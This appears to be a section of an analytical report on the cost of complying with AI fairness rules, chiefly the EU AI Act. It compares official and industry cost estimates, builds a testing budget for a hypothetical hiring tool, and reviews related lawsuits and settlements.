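The half-and-half split is an assumption, and the figures for the smallest firms are probably too high now. A firm with 20 employees is unlikely to assign one of them to maintain the quality system full time, and the Act now lets smaller firms scale that system to their size. But compliance must still cost smaller firms more relative to their size, because a fairness test needs the same number of applicants whatever the size of the firm running it.

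The cost per customer also depends on how many customers there are. If the shortlisting company sells the same tool to 200 employers, the €29,277 comes to €146 each. With five customers, it comes to €5,855 each. A firm that builds a separate system for every customer can't spread the cost. The version built on a language model falls in between, because the company has to repeat some tests with different employers' text.

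### How well the model holds up

The wage of €32 an hour is the easiest assumption to challenge. Most of the experts at the contractors' workshop considered it too low for people who work on AI. The contractors kept it, arguing that the critics worked in richer parts of the EU and that an average was reasonable for the EU as a whole. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, called a single wage a radical simplification because AI developers and compliance specialists both earn high salaries. Doubling all the labour costs, including those of the extra staff, raises the total to about €53,000, or 31 percent of the system's price.

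A more serious problem with the 17 percent figure is that the contractors assumed compliance costs are proportional to a system's price. They counted a €340,000 system as two units and a €17,000 system as a tenth of one, which would put the cheaper system's compliance cost at €2,928. Some compliance work grows with a system's complexity, but much of it doesn't. If the shortlisting company spends only €50,000 on its tool because it rents a language model, it still needs thousands of labelled applicants, and the full €29,277 would be 59 percent of the price. A company should therefore estimate its own hours rather than take 17 percent of its development budget.

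The contractors also left out several costs:

- They excluded legal advice, although companies told them that they would need it for every requirement. They found hourly fees of €250 to €1,600, so 20 hours would add between €5,000 and €32,000.
- They listed changes to a system's design that would make it easier to explain, but put no price on them.
- They mostly ignored the cost of the first few years, when staff are still learning and few assessors are available.
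- They named delayed market entry as a major cost but didn't calculate it. If the shortlisting tool would earn €40,000 a month, spending three months collecting new applicants for a second test would cost €120,000, four times the estimate for all five requirements.

The estimate also predates the Act. The contractors took their five requirements from a policy paper the Commission published in 2020, and warned that the missing detail severely limited what they could calculate. The hours in the table also predate AI agents that can write test scripts and draft documents. These agents probably save some of that time, though a person still has to judge who is qualified and check the result.

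Most of these corrections would raise the cost, but removing outside certification would lower it. The contractors assumed that every high-risk system would go through it, and the final law doesn't require it for hiring tools. €29,277 is probably too low for a first hiring tool that the company tests properly, and it may be too high for a tenth product that shares its staff, procedures and test data with the other nine.

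### The Commission's own lower figure

The European Commission used the study in its 2021 impact assessment but estimated a cost of only €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It excluded robustness and accuracy, because firms have to make sure their products work anyway, and human oversight, because that cost falls mainly on the user. The other three requirements come to €10,780, from which the Commission subtracted about a third for work that firms would do without the law. It estimated the user's oversight cost separately at €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

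All the published figures for a single system, and the version with higher wages, therefore start from the same list of activities.

| Version | What it counts | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's assessment | Three of the five requirements, less about a third | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Study, average firm in 2025 | All five, less 36 percent | €18,629 |
| Study, firm that does none of the work yet | All five | €29,277 |
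| The same firm with labour costs doubled | All five | About €53,000 |

The Commission was right that the provider doesn't pay for oversight, but the employer does, so the cost to the economy is the same. Its argument about accuracy is weaker for fairness, because market pressure might lead the shortlisting company to measure overall accuracy, but not to count the qualified women the tool rejects.

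The Commission also left out the cost of a new quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* reports that Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already have one and that including the cost would be "misleading". That is reasonable for medical devices, where existing law already calls for such a system, but a start-up that sells only hiring software may never have needed one. The Commission's contractors had concluded that small and medium-sized firms were less likely to have one and would face high set-up costs.

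Even €7,000 is a lot for some firms. According to Commission data, firms with fewer than ten employees produce an average of €69,000 of value added a year, which is roughly sales minus what they buy from other firms. Compliance for one high-risk system would cost them about 10 percent of that, compared with 0.01 percent of value added for the average large company. The Commission still refused to exempt small firms, because a small software company can affect millions of people.

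The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave the assessment a negative overall opinion in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Voss attributes the negative opinion to the high costs predicted for small firms.

In its assessment, the Commission considered hiring software that is profitable only if the provider doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. If the law drove that product off the market, the provider would lose real sales, but the Commission accepted this loss because it put the right not to suffer discrimination first. The same outcome would look like a failure of the law in an estimate that counts only the provider's losses.

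### The dispute over €31 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published much higher figures. The think tank belongs to ITIF, an American organisation that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent and that a small or medium-sized firm would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. The contractors published a rebuttal, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021).

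CEPS is right about the €31 billion. The contractors calculated what the rules would cost if they applied to every AI system in the EU and no firm already did any of the required work. Their high estimate adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025, so Mueller almost certainly took the number from there. But the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the contractors assumed are 10 percent of the total. With only those systems counted, and with the contractors' deduction for work firms already do, the five-year cost falls to between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion. Outside certification of every high-risk system would raise the upper figure to €4.4 billion.

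Mueller has a better case against the 10 percent figure. He told Tech Monitor that it was arbitrary, and the contractors wrote that the real share was unknown. The Commission's range of 5 to 15 percent isn't a measurement either. Mueller instead claimed that up to 35 percent of the economy is in sectors that the law calls high-risk, but the law doesn't classify whole sectors. A school's AI system for deciding whom to admit is high-risk, while its system for planning bus routes normally isn't. Even if 35 percent of all AI systems were high-risk, the cost would be about €11 billion, not €31 billion.

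The two sides also disagreed about whether to count work that firms already do as a cost of the law. The Commission argued that ordinary companies check accuracy anyway, so the law doesn't cause that cost. Mueller replied that if this were true, the law would be unnecessary. The Commission answered that it couldn't leave people's rights to companies' goodwill. Both sides have a point, because a law adds costs and protection mainly at firms that wouldn't otherwise do the work. Anyone who deducts existing practice from the costs should therefore deduct it from the benefits too.

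Mueller's €400,000 figure was closer to the source than CEPS admitted. CEPS objected that its original numbers were different and that he had probably added €330,000 for setting up a quality system to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. But the contractors had added the same two costs themselves and published the total, €401,450, as their highest first-year cost for a company with 100 employees.

Mueller wrongly applied that number to a smaller firm. According to Tech Monitor, he meant a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, and the contractors' range for 50 employees is €216,000 to €319,000. His press release also describes the firm as typical, but the figure is the maximum for a company that has no quality system and pays for outside audits. The Commission overcorrected by calling it a "truly exceptional case". Young software firms may commonly start without a quality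 system, although it is not common to face the highest cost at every step.

Mueller's predicted fall in investment depends on how investors and customers respond to higher prices, and the contractors didn't estimate that response. A 17 percent cost increase need not reduce investment by 17 percent. Demand could even rise if buyers trust regulated tools more, as the Commission expected. Neither side had direct evidence of how investors or customers would respond.

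In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson criticised both sides in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They noted that the Commission's assessment left out some of the study's cost categories, and that the Center had missed this because it treated the two documents as one. This confusion explains much of the argument, because the Commission could truthfully say that its assessment did not contain the €400,000 figure, even though it had paid for the study that did, as Mueller could point out.

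The €31 billion figure is still in use despite the correction. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* has it in the headline and lists the 2021 study among its references.

### Newer official figures

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, projected savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million for businesses, public authorities and citizens. According to Bonini (2025), in *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act*, at least €225 million a year would come from extending the easier rules for small firms, including the shorter technical file, to somewhat larger ones.

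These savings are surprisingly large compared with the original cost estimate. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance for all high-risk systems would cost at most €100 million to €500 million in 2025. The proposal would save a similar amount while leaving the main requirements for those systems unchanged. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, because the proposal also removes a duty to train staff that applied to many companies without high-risk systems. Still, the comparison suggests that the Commission's first estimate was too low, its estimate of the savings is too high, or both.

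News reports often cite a much larger saving of €5 billion. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives this as the most that businesses could save in total by 2029 from a package of changes to rules on AI, cybersecurity and data. Bonini reports it as a yearly amount, which would overstate the total saving several times over.

The Commission carried out no impact assessment for the omnibus, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) rejects this argument and calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. The criticism is fair, because the estimates should count possible harm as well as savings. A shorter file might save the shortlisting company 50 hours but make it harder for an authority to discover that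 the tool rejects qualified women. The omnibus figures leave out such harm, repeating the mistake of the 2021 debate, which counted costs and mostly ignored benefits.

Britain took a broader approach. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, from 2023, models several effects that the EU study left out:

- how far regulation makes customers trust AI and buy more of it
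- how uncertainty about the rules affects investment
- what regulators themselves spend
- what companies outside the AI industry pay when they build their own systems

The UK government points out in its annexes that the EU study calculated only total compliance costs, and adds effects on small firms and on the prices customers pay. These are better questions, but answering them takes more assumptions, because nobody has a standard table for trust like the one the German government has for meetings. One of the main conclusions is that lawmakers should aim bans carefully at harmful outcomes to avoid accidentally removing low-risk products.

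The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimates what suppliers of general-purpose models would spend to comply with a draft of the Act, as a percentage of the total investment needed to build such a model. That percentage is useful for judging whether a large AI laboratory can afford to comply, but not whether the shortlisting company can, since the company rents the model for a small fraction of that investment and has to pay for its own tests.

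Colorado's legislature estimated only the cost of the state's own work under its new AI law, so a company can't use that figure to estimate the cost of notices, explanations and human reviews.

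## What the work costs in practice, and what omitting it costs

The official estimates come from models, and few people have timed the real work. The observations come from a small number of companies, most of which don't build hiring tools, and each observation measures something different.

### Staff hours

The most useful figure comes from *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), which studied one chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A team of lawyers and engineers spent 72 hours checking it by hand against Articles 8 to 15. They found eight problems, one of which was that nobody had tested the chatbot for bias. The 72 hours don't include the work of fixing these problems, which the company still had to do.

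In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Its products aren't high-risk, but it was preparing for the Act anyway. In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes turning 14 legal requirements into a list of actions, a total of 12 working hours. Management considered 90 minutes the longest it could spare. Later, drawing some of the diagrams for the technical file took about eight hours. These figures exclude the time of Jarvers, the company's governance officer, who had extracted the requirements from the law beforehand. The developers rated technical documentation as a lot of effort for little benefit. They also didn't know whether to write the full file or wait for the simplified form the Commission had promised smaller firms.

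Large companies can spend far more. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes an outside audit of AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca in late 2021, which took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work. About four full-time staff had also coordinated the company's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The auditors interviewed people and read documents but didn't test any models, so even an audit this long could miss the shortlisting tool's 10-point gap.

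Short public documents take little time to write. British public bodies describe their algorithms on a government form, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). Most teams need three to five hours to fill it in once they have the information, according to the government's guidance. The guidance doesn't estimate how long it takes to collect that information from colleagues and suppliers, or to get any approval needed from the legal and communications departments. A Hugging Face researcher needed 40 minutes for each model card, not counting any testing.

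Surveys give limited evidence of how many hours fairness and accountability work takes. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), seven of 15 practitioners reported spending less than ten hours a month on duties under laws such as the AI Act and data protection law. Most of their organisations were still at an early stage and relied on manual checklists, so the low hours partly reflect work they had not yet started.

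For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in autumn 2025. A small legal technology firm described extra rounds of compliance and legal review during development. But Empion, which sells AI for human resources, said it had always considered compliance documentation part of good engineering. For a firm like that, much of the paperwork isn't a compliance cost. The German AI Association (2026) quotes an industrial company that spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" and calls such cases representative. It took the example from Hacker and colleagues' interviews, so the quotation isn't separate evidence.

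### Data and labels

The advisory chatbot shows how a data problem can take longer to fix than to find. The company had trained it on 42,000 examples but could identify the source of only 67 percent. The rest, nearly 14,000, came from a contractor with no documented quality process. At one minute each, tracing them would take about 230 hours, three times as long as the whole manual review. Recording the source when the contractor delivered the data would have taken very little time.

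In a 2020 contract, Northeastern University agreed to audit a tool that Pymetrics sold for scoring job applicants on online games. The contract lists data Pymetrics had collected for bias tests from a general set of about 8,000 people, balanced by sex and ethnicity. It doesn't mention any judgement of who among them was qualified for a job, so auditors could use the set to calculate selection rates but not true positive rates.

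The shortlisting company needs those judgements for the 5,360 applicants in its release test, and making them takes a lot of time. The earlier figure of 268 hours allows three minutes per application, which is quick for a decision that every later result depends on. If two people each spent six minutes on every application, the work would take 1,072 hours, and the company could also measure how often they disagree. Both figures rest on assumed reading times, and a trial with 100 applications would soon show which is closer.

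### Audit fees

Only a few prices for bias audits are public, and most come from companies that sell the audits. *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) advertises an audit under New York City's law for $1,950 for one tool, or $3,950 for two or three. Langley says other independent auditors charge $1,500 to $2,000 and large firms charge tens of thousands of dollars for complicated jobs, but these figures are hard to check because most firms don't publish prices. Another vendor, SOMA, charges $9,000 for an audit and help with posting the results, and promises both within 21 days.

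Langley also tells customers to buy a new audit after any significant change to the tool, which goes beyond the city's annual requirement. A company can do most of that retesting itself.

The Pymetrics contract is better evidence than an advertisement because it records an agreed price. The company was to pay Northeastern $104,465 for about four months' work. *Algorithm Audits*, the audit team's own account, confirms that both parties signed and Pymetrics paid. The higher price covered much more than a table of selection rates. The auditors could read the source code, watch the company build a model, and train models on deliberately unbalanced data to test whether the bias correction still worked. Pymetrics didn't know in advance which tests they would run.

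The audit contract defined fairness as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between groups for every model before release. Even a thorough audit covers only what its contract specifies. Fortune (2026) reported in May on a study of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that found racial disparities in the vendor's tools. A model can pass on a general test group and still produce a disparity among the people who apply to a particular employer, which may explain part of the difference between the audit and the study. The models may also have changed in the years since the audit.

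### Computing

Running tests usually takes much less time and money than preparing them. The automated checks that Paul and Nandy built for the chatbot added about 45 minutes to each release, including 32 minutes of attempts to break the chatbot. For a much larger evaluation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, researchers at Stanford spent about $38,000 on commercial models in 2022 and used roughly 19,500 hours of graphics processor time on open ones. They compared 30 models on dozens of tasks, whereas the shortlisting company tests one product.

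Its 40,000-call test of names would cost much less. Suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If each call sends 3,000 tokens and returns 300, the test uses 120 million tokens of input and 12 million of output. At an assumed €1 per million for input and €5 for output, it would cost €180. A model ten times as expensive would cost €1,800. If that model also generated long reasoning, bringing its output to 2,000 tokens per call, the cost would rise to €5,200. The company should redo this calculation with its supplier's current prices, but computing would not be the main expense at any plausible price.

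### Accuracy

If a fairness requirement rules out the most accurate version of a tool, the company has to accept a less accurate one.

Suppose the shortlisting tool's cut-off is the score at which an applicant is as likely to be qualified as not, which is where it makes the fewest mistakes. To raise the true positive rate for women to 80 percent, the tool must shortlist 12 more qualified women. If 40 percent of the women just below the cut-off are qualified, the company has to add 30 women to include those 12, and the other 18 are unqualified. The tool's correct decisions fall from 816 to 810 out of 1,000 applicants.

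The requirement doesn't reduce accuracy if the tool was making an avoidable mistake. Perhaps it missed those 12 women because it deducted points for career breaks that had no bearing on the job. If removing the deduction corrects those 12 results and changes no others, the tool assesses 828 applicants correctly. The fairness test would then have given the company a reason to look for a more accurate version that was already possible.

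Faulty labels can also make an improved tool appear to lose accuracy when it hasn't. If past assessors overlooked some qualified women, the tool will be marked wrong each time it shortlists one of them.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores to calculate what fairness would cost a lender. With one cut-off for everybody, the lender would keep 99.3 percent of the highest possible profit. Requiring equal true positive rates would reduce this to 92.8 percent, equalised odds to 80.2 percent and equal selection rates to 69.8 percent. The lender's profit therefore depended more on which fairness measure it used than on whether it used one. These are calculations from a single existing score, and no lender tried the policies.

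*Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) covers real problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In each, a public programme had to choose which people or cases would get limited help. Adjusting the selection after the model was trained made it much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy.

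The two studies are compatible. A programme that can help only a fixed number of people loses little by exchanging some candidates near the cut-off, because many of them have almost the same score. Hardt's lender could make any number of loans, so a fairness rule could force it to make unprofitable ones or refuse profitable ones. A shortlist of fixed length is closer to the public programmes, but American law forbids hiring tools from using a separate cut-off for each group, so the company can't assume it will get the same result. It should record the accuracy and the gap for every version it trains, to see how much accuracy, if any, its own tool loses when the gap narrows.

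### Time

Delay can cost more than any fee. For DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act*, interviewers asked nine start-ups and small firms in spring 2023 how long compliance would take. Half expected 6 to 12 months and the others expected longer. The law wasn't final, and most of the companies knew only its outline, so their answers show what worried them at the time rather than how long compliance takes.

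Audit lengths are known in a few cases. AstraZeneca's took 14 weeks, Pymetrics's took about four months, and SOMA advertises 21 days. An audit delays sales only if the company waits for it. If the shortlisting tool would earn €40,000 a month, waiting 21 days would cost about €28,000 and waiting four months would cost €160,000. A company can avoid most of this by collecting test data and booking the auditor while it is still building the tool.

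### A first-year budget for the shortlisting tool

The budget below covers the version built on a language model, which needs both the test on real applicants and the test of names. The low case uses the €32 hourly wage from the official study, and the high case uses twice that. For simplicity, one dollar counts as one euro.

| Item | Low case | High case | Next year | With a second product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
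| Judging 5,360 applications | €8,600 (268 hours) | €68,600 (1,072 hours) | Again if the tool fails or the applicants change | Shared only if it selects people for similar jobs |
| 40,000 model calls | €200 | €1,800 | Again after each change of model or prompt | Separate |
| Running and analysing the tests | €2,300 (72 hours) | €13,800 (216 hours) | Again after each change | Scripts shared, analysis separate |
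| Model card and technical file | €4,800 (150 hours) | €19,200 (300 hours) | Updates only | Templates and company procedures shared |
| Outside bias audit | €2,000 | €9,000 | Every year | Separate, perhaps with a discount |
| Total | €17,900 | €112,400 | | |

The 72 hours for analysis come from the manual review of the chatbot, which is the nearest observed figure, although that team did a different job. The high case allows for three rounds: a failed test, a repair that doesn't work and a final test. The 150 hours for documents are the official estimate, and the high case doubles them because the company has to get information from its model supplier.

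The total depends most on how much time people spend judging each application. Going from 3 minutes to 12 adds about €26,000 to the low case, and going from 12 minutes to 3 removes about €51,000 from the high case. The company could save just as much in the high case by loosening its fairness threshold from 5 points to 10, because it would then need only a quarter as many applicants, but saving money would be a bad reason to choose a threshold. It would be better to agree with a few large customers that their recruiters will judge a sample of applications under common instructions.

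The company may be tempted to leave this item out if it already has recruiters' old decisions. That would save between half and three-fifths of the budget, but the company would be relying on the judgements most likely to contain the bias it is looking for.

The table omits several costs. The company also needs some legal advice and a quality management system, which the official study prices higher than this whole budget. It may lose sales while it waits for results. An audit as deep as the one Pymetrics bought would nearly double the high total.

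### Savings from a second product

Vendors and officials often expect the work to cost less after a company's first product. The saving is large when the next product is similar and small when the company enters a new field. Suppose, in the high case, that a second tool also shortlists applicants for office jobs. The company can test it on the same judged applications, provided that nobody used them to build it. If the analysis and documents take half as long, the second tool costs about €27,300, 76 percent less than the first. If it selects nurses instead, the company has to judge a new set of applications and pays about €95,900, a saving of only 15 percent.

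Audit prices don't fall much either. At Langley's rates, auditing two tools costs $1,975 each, slightly more than auditing one, and auditing three costs about $1,317 each.

A company can also reuse work that it does for other reasons. The start-up in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study installed one logging tool to meet the Act's logging requirement and to find bugs. Its engineers had previously relied on customers' incomplete descriptions of errors. They wanted the tool anyway, so little of its cost is due to the Act. Similarly, the online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with German rules on risk management in banks. This is one bank's impression. It supports accepting the same documents under both sets of rules, but it doesn't show that the work is cheap, and a start-up that sells only hiring software would have no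 banking documents to reuse.

### Savings from automation

Paul and Nandy's software found the same eight problems in the chatbot in 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing what the software had flagged, so making the software faster could save at most four more hours.

The comparison favours the software in several ways. Paul and Nandy built it themselves, and they measured the labour for only one product, leaving out the hours spent writing the software's 43 checks. Somebody also had to choose the pass marks, which the software records without showing that they are appropriate. The software doesn't cover organisational duties such as quality management, either.

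For documents, the time saved depends on how much checking a draft needs. In Toma, Grewal and Bezemer's first experiment with automatic model cards, people had to correct about 10 percent of the sections. Readers don't know beforehand which sections are wrong, so somebody has to check them all. Suppose an AI system takes over 100 of the 150 hours of writing in the low case, and a person then spends 15 minutes checking each of 100 sections. The checking takes 25 hours, so the net saving is 75 hours.

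If the company also gets the full 75 percent reduction on its analysis, the two savings together cut the low budget by 23 percent and the high one by 18 percent. The combined saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the headline figure, because neither kind of software assesses applications.

A language model could also judge the applications, at very little cost. But it may share the bias under test, and if the company used the model that powers its own tool, it would be checking that model's judgments against themselves. A safer approach is to have a different model judge all the applications and two people independently judge a random sample. The company can then see how often the model is wrong about men and about women. If the error rates differ, the measured gap between the sexes can't be trusted without a correction, which adds uncertainty. This approach would probably save some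 labelling hours, but the company should run a pilot to find out how many before it cuts the budget.

### Rework and fairness debt

Skipping the work early can make it more expensive later. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* cites a 2010 estimate that fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. The estimate is for ordinary bugs, and software researchers have had trouble tracing the data behind such ratios.

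The example suggests a better reason to expect expensive rework. During design, the company could have decided in an hour's meeting not to deduct points for career breaks. After the failed test, it has to repair the tool and judge a new sample of applicants, which takes at least 268 hours. Most of the extra time is needed because the first test used up its data, which doesn't happen with an ordinary bug.

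Some researchers call such postponed costs *fairness debt*. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) defines it as decisions that bring short-term benefits but make later corrections costly or impractical, with serious effects on society. The term extends the older idea of technical debt, in which a programmer takes a shortcut that later requires extra maintenance. The 14,000 training examples of unknown origin are a good example of fairness debt.

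The evidence for fairness debt is thin. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people on four projects. These match the interviewees and projects in their later study of fairness testing, so the two papers aren't independent. The interviewees described repairing biased systems by finding more varied data, retraining models or managing a crisis with users. One recalled that while the team searched for a better model, the client kept asking, "Okay, but what about the software?" None of them reported what a repair cost or how much cheaper it would have been earlier. It is plausible that delay makes repairs more expensive, but no one has measured by how much.

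The comparison with debt is also misleading in one respect, because a company usually bears the consequences of its own technical shortcuts, whereas most of the harm from fairness debt falls on applicants, who lose interviews. The company has a financial reason to fix the problem only if customers, regulators or courts make it bear some of that harm.

### Fines, settlements and lawsuits

American cases over automated decisions show what passing the harm back can cost.

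| Company | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup, online tutoring | Its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. | $365,000 settlement with the EEOC in 2023 |
| SafeRent, tenant screening | Its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers. | Settlement of about $2.3 million, approved in November 2024 |
| Earnest, student loans | It failed to test its lending models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants, among other faults. | $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts in July 2025 |
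| Workday, hiring software | Its screening tools disadvantaged older applicants. | A judge let a collective claim proceed in May 2025 |

iTutorGroup could have prevented its case without fairness testing. According to the EEOC, the company had programmed age limits into its software, so anyone who read the rules could have found them. The settlement came to about $1,800 for each of the more than 200 rejected applicants. The Earnest case is the most relevant warning for the shortlisting company, because the Massachusetts attorney general treated the lack of testing as a fault in itself.

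The payment may not be the most serious consequence. SafeRent, which denied wrongdoing, also agreed to stop scoring applicants with housing vouchers for five years unless an independent body validated the score. In the Workday case, the main concern is the possible scale, since the company told the court that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the 2026 study of Pymetrics, points out that when one vendor dominates a field, its faults can appear across the whole sector. Those faults can also expose the vendor to claims from all of its customers' applicants at once.

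Fines can quickly exceed the cost of compliance. In New York City, the maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day for later ones, so two days without a required audit could cost more than Langley's fee. DLA Piper expects more investigations and higher penalties now that the state has criticized the city's enforcement. Under the EU AI Act, companies that breach the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

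The low testing budget pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a settlement as large as SafeRent's by 0.8 percentage points, and the high budget if it reduces that chance by about 5. Nobody knows how likely such a settlement is. The four cases became public because someone sued or investigated, so we can't tell from them how many other vendors had similar faults but faced neither. The low budget seems worth spending to reduce legal risk, but the high one is harder to justify on that basis alone.

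This calculation includes only the company's losses, not the applicants', so a company that tests only as much as its own legal risk justifies will test too little.
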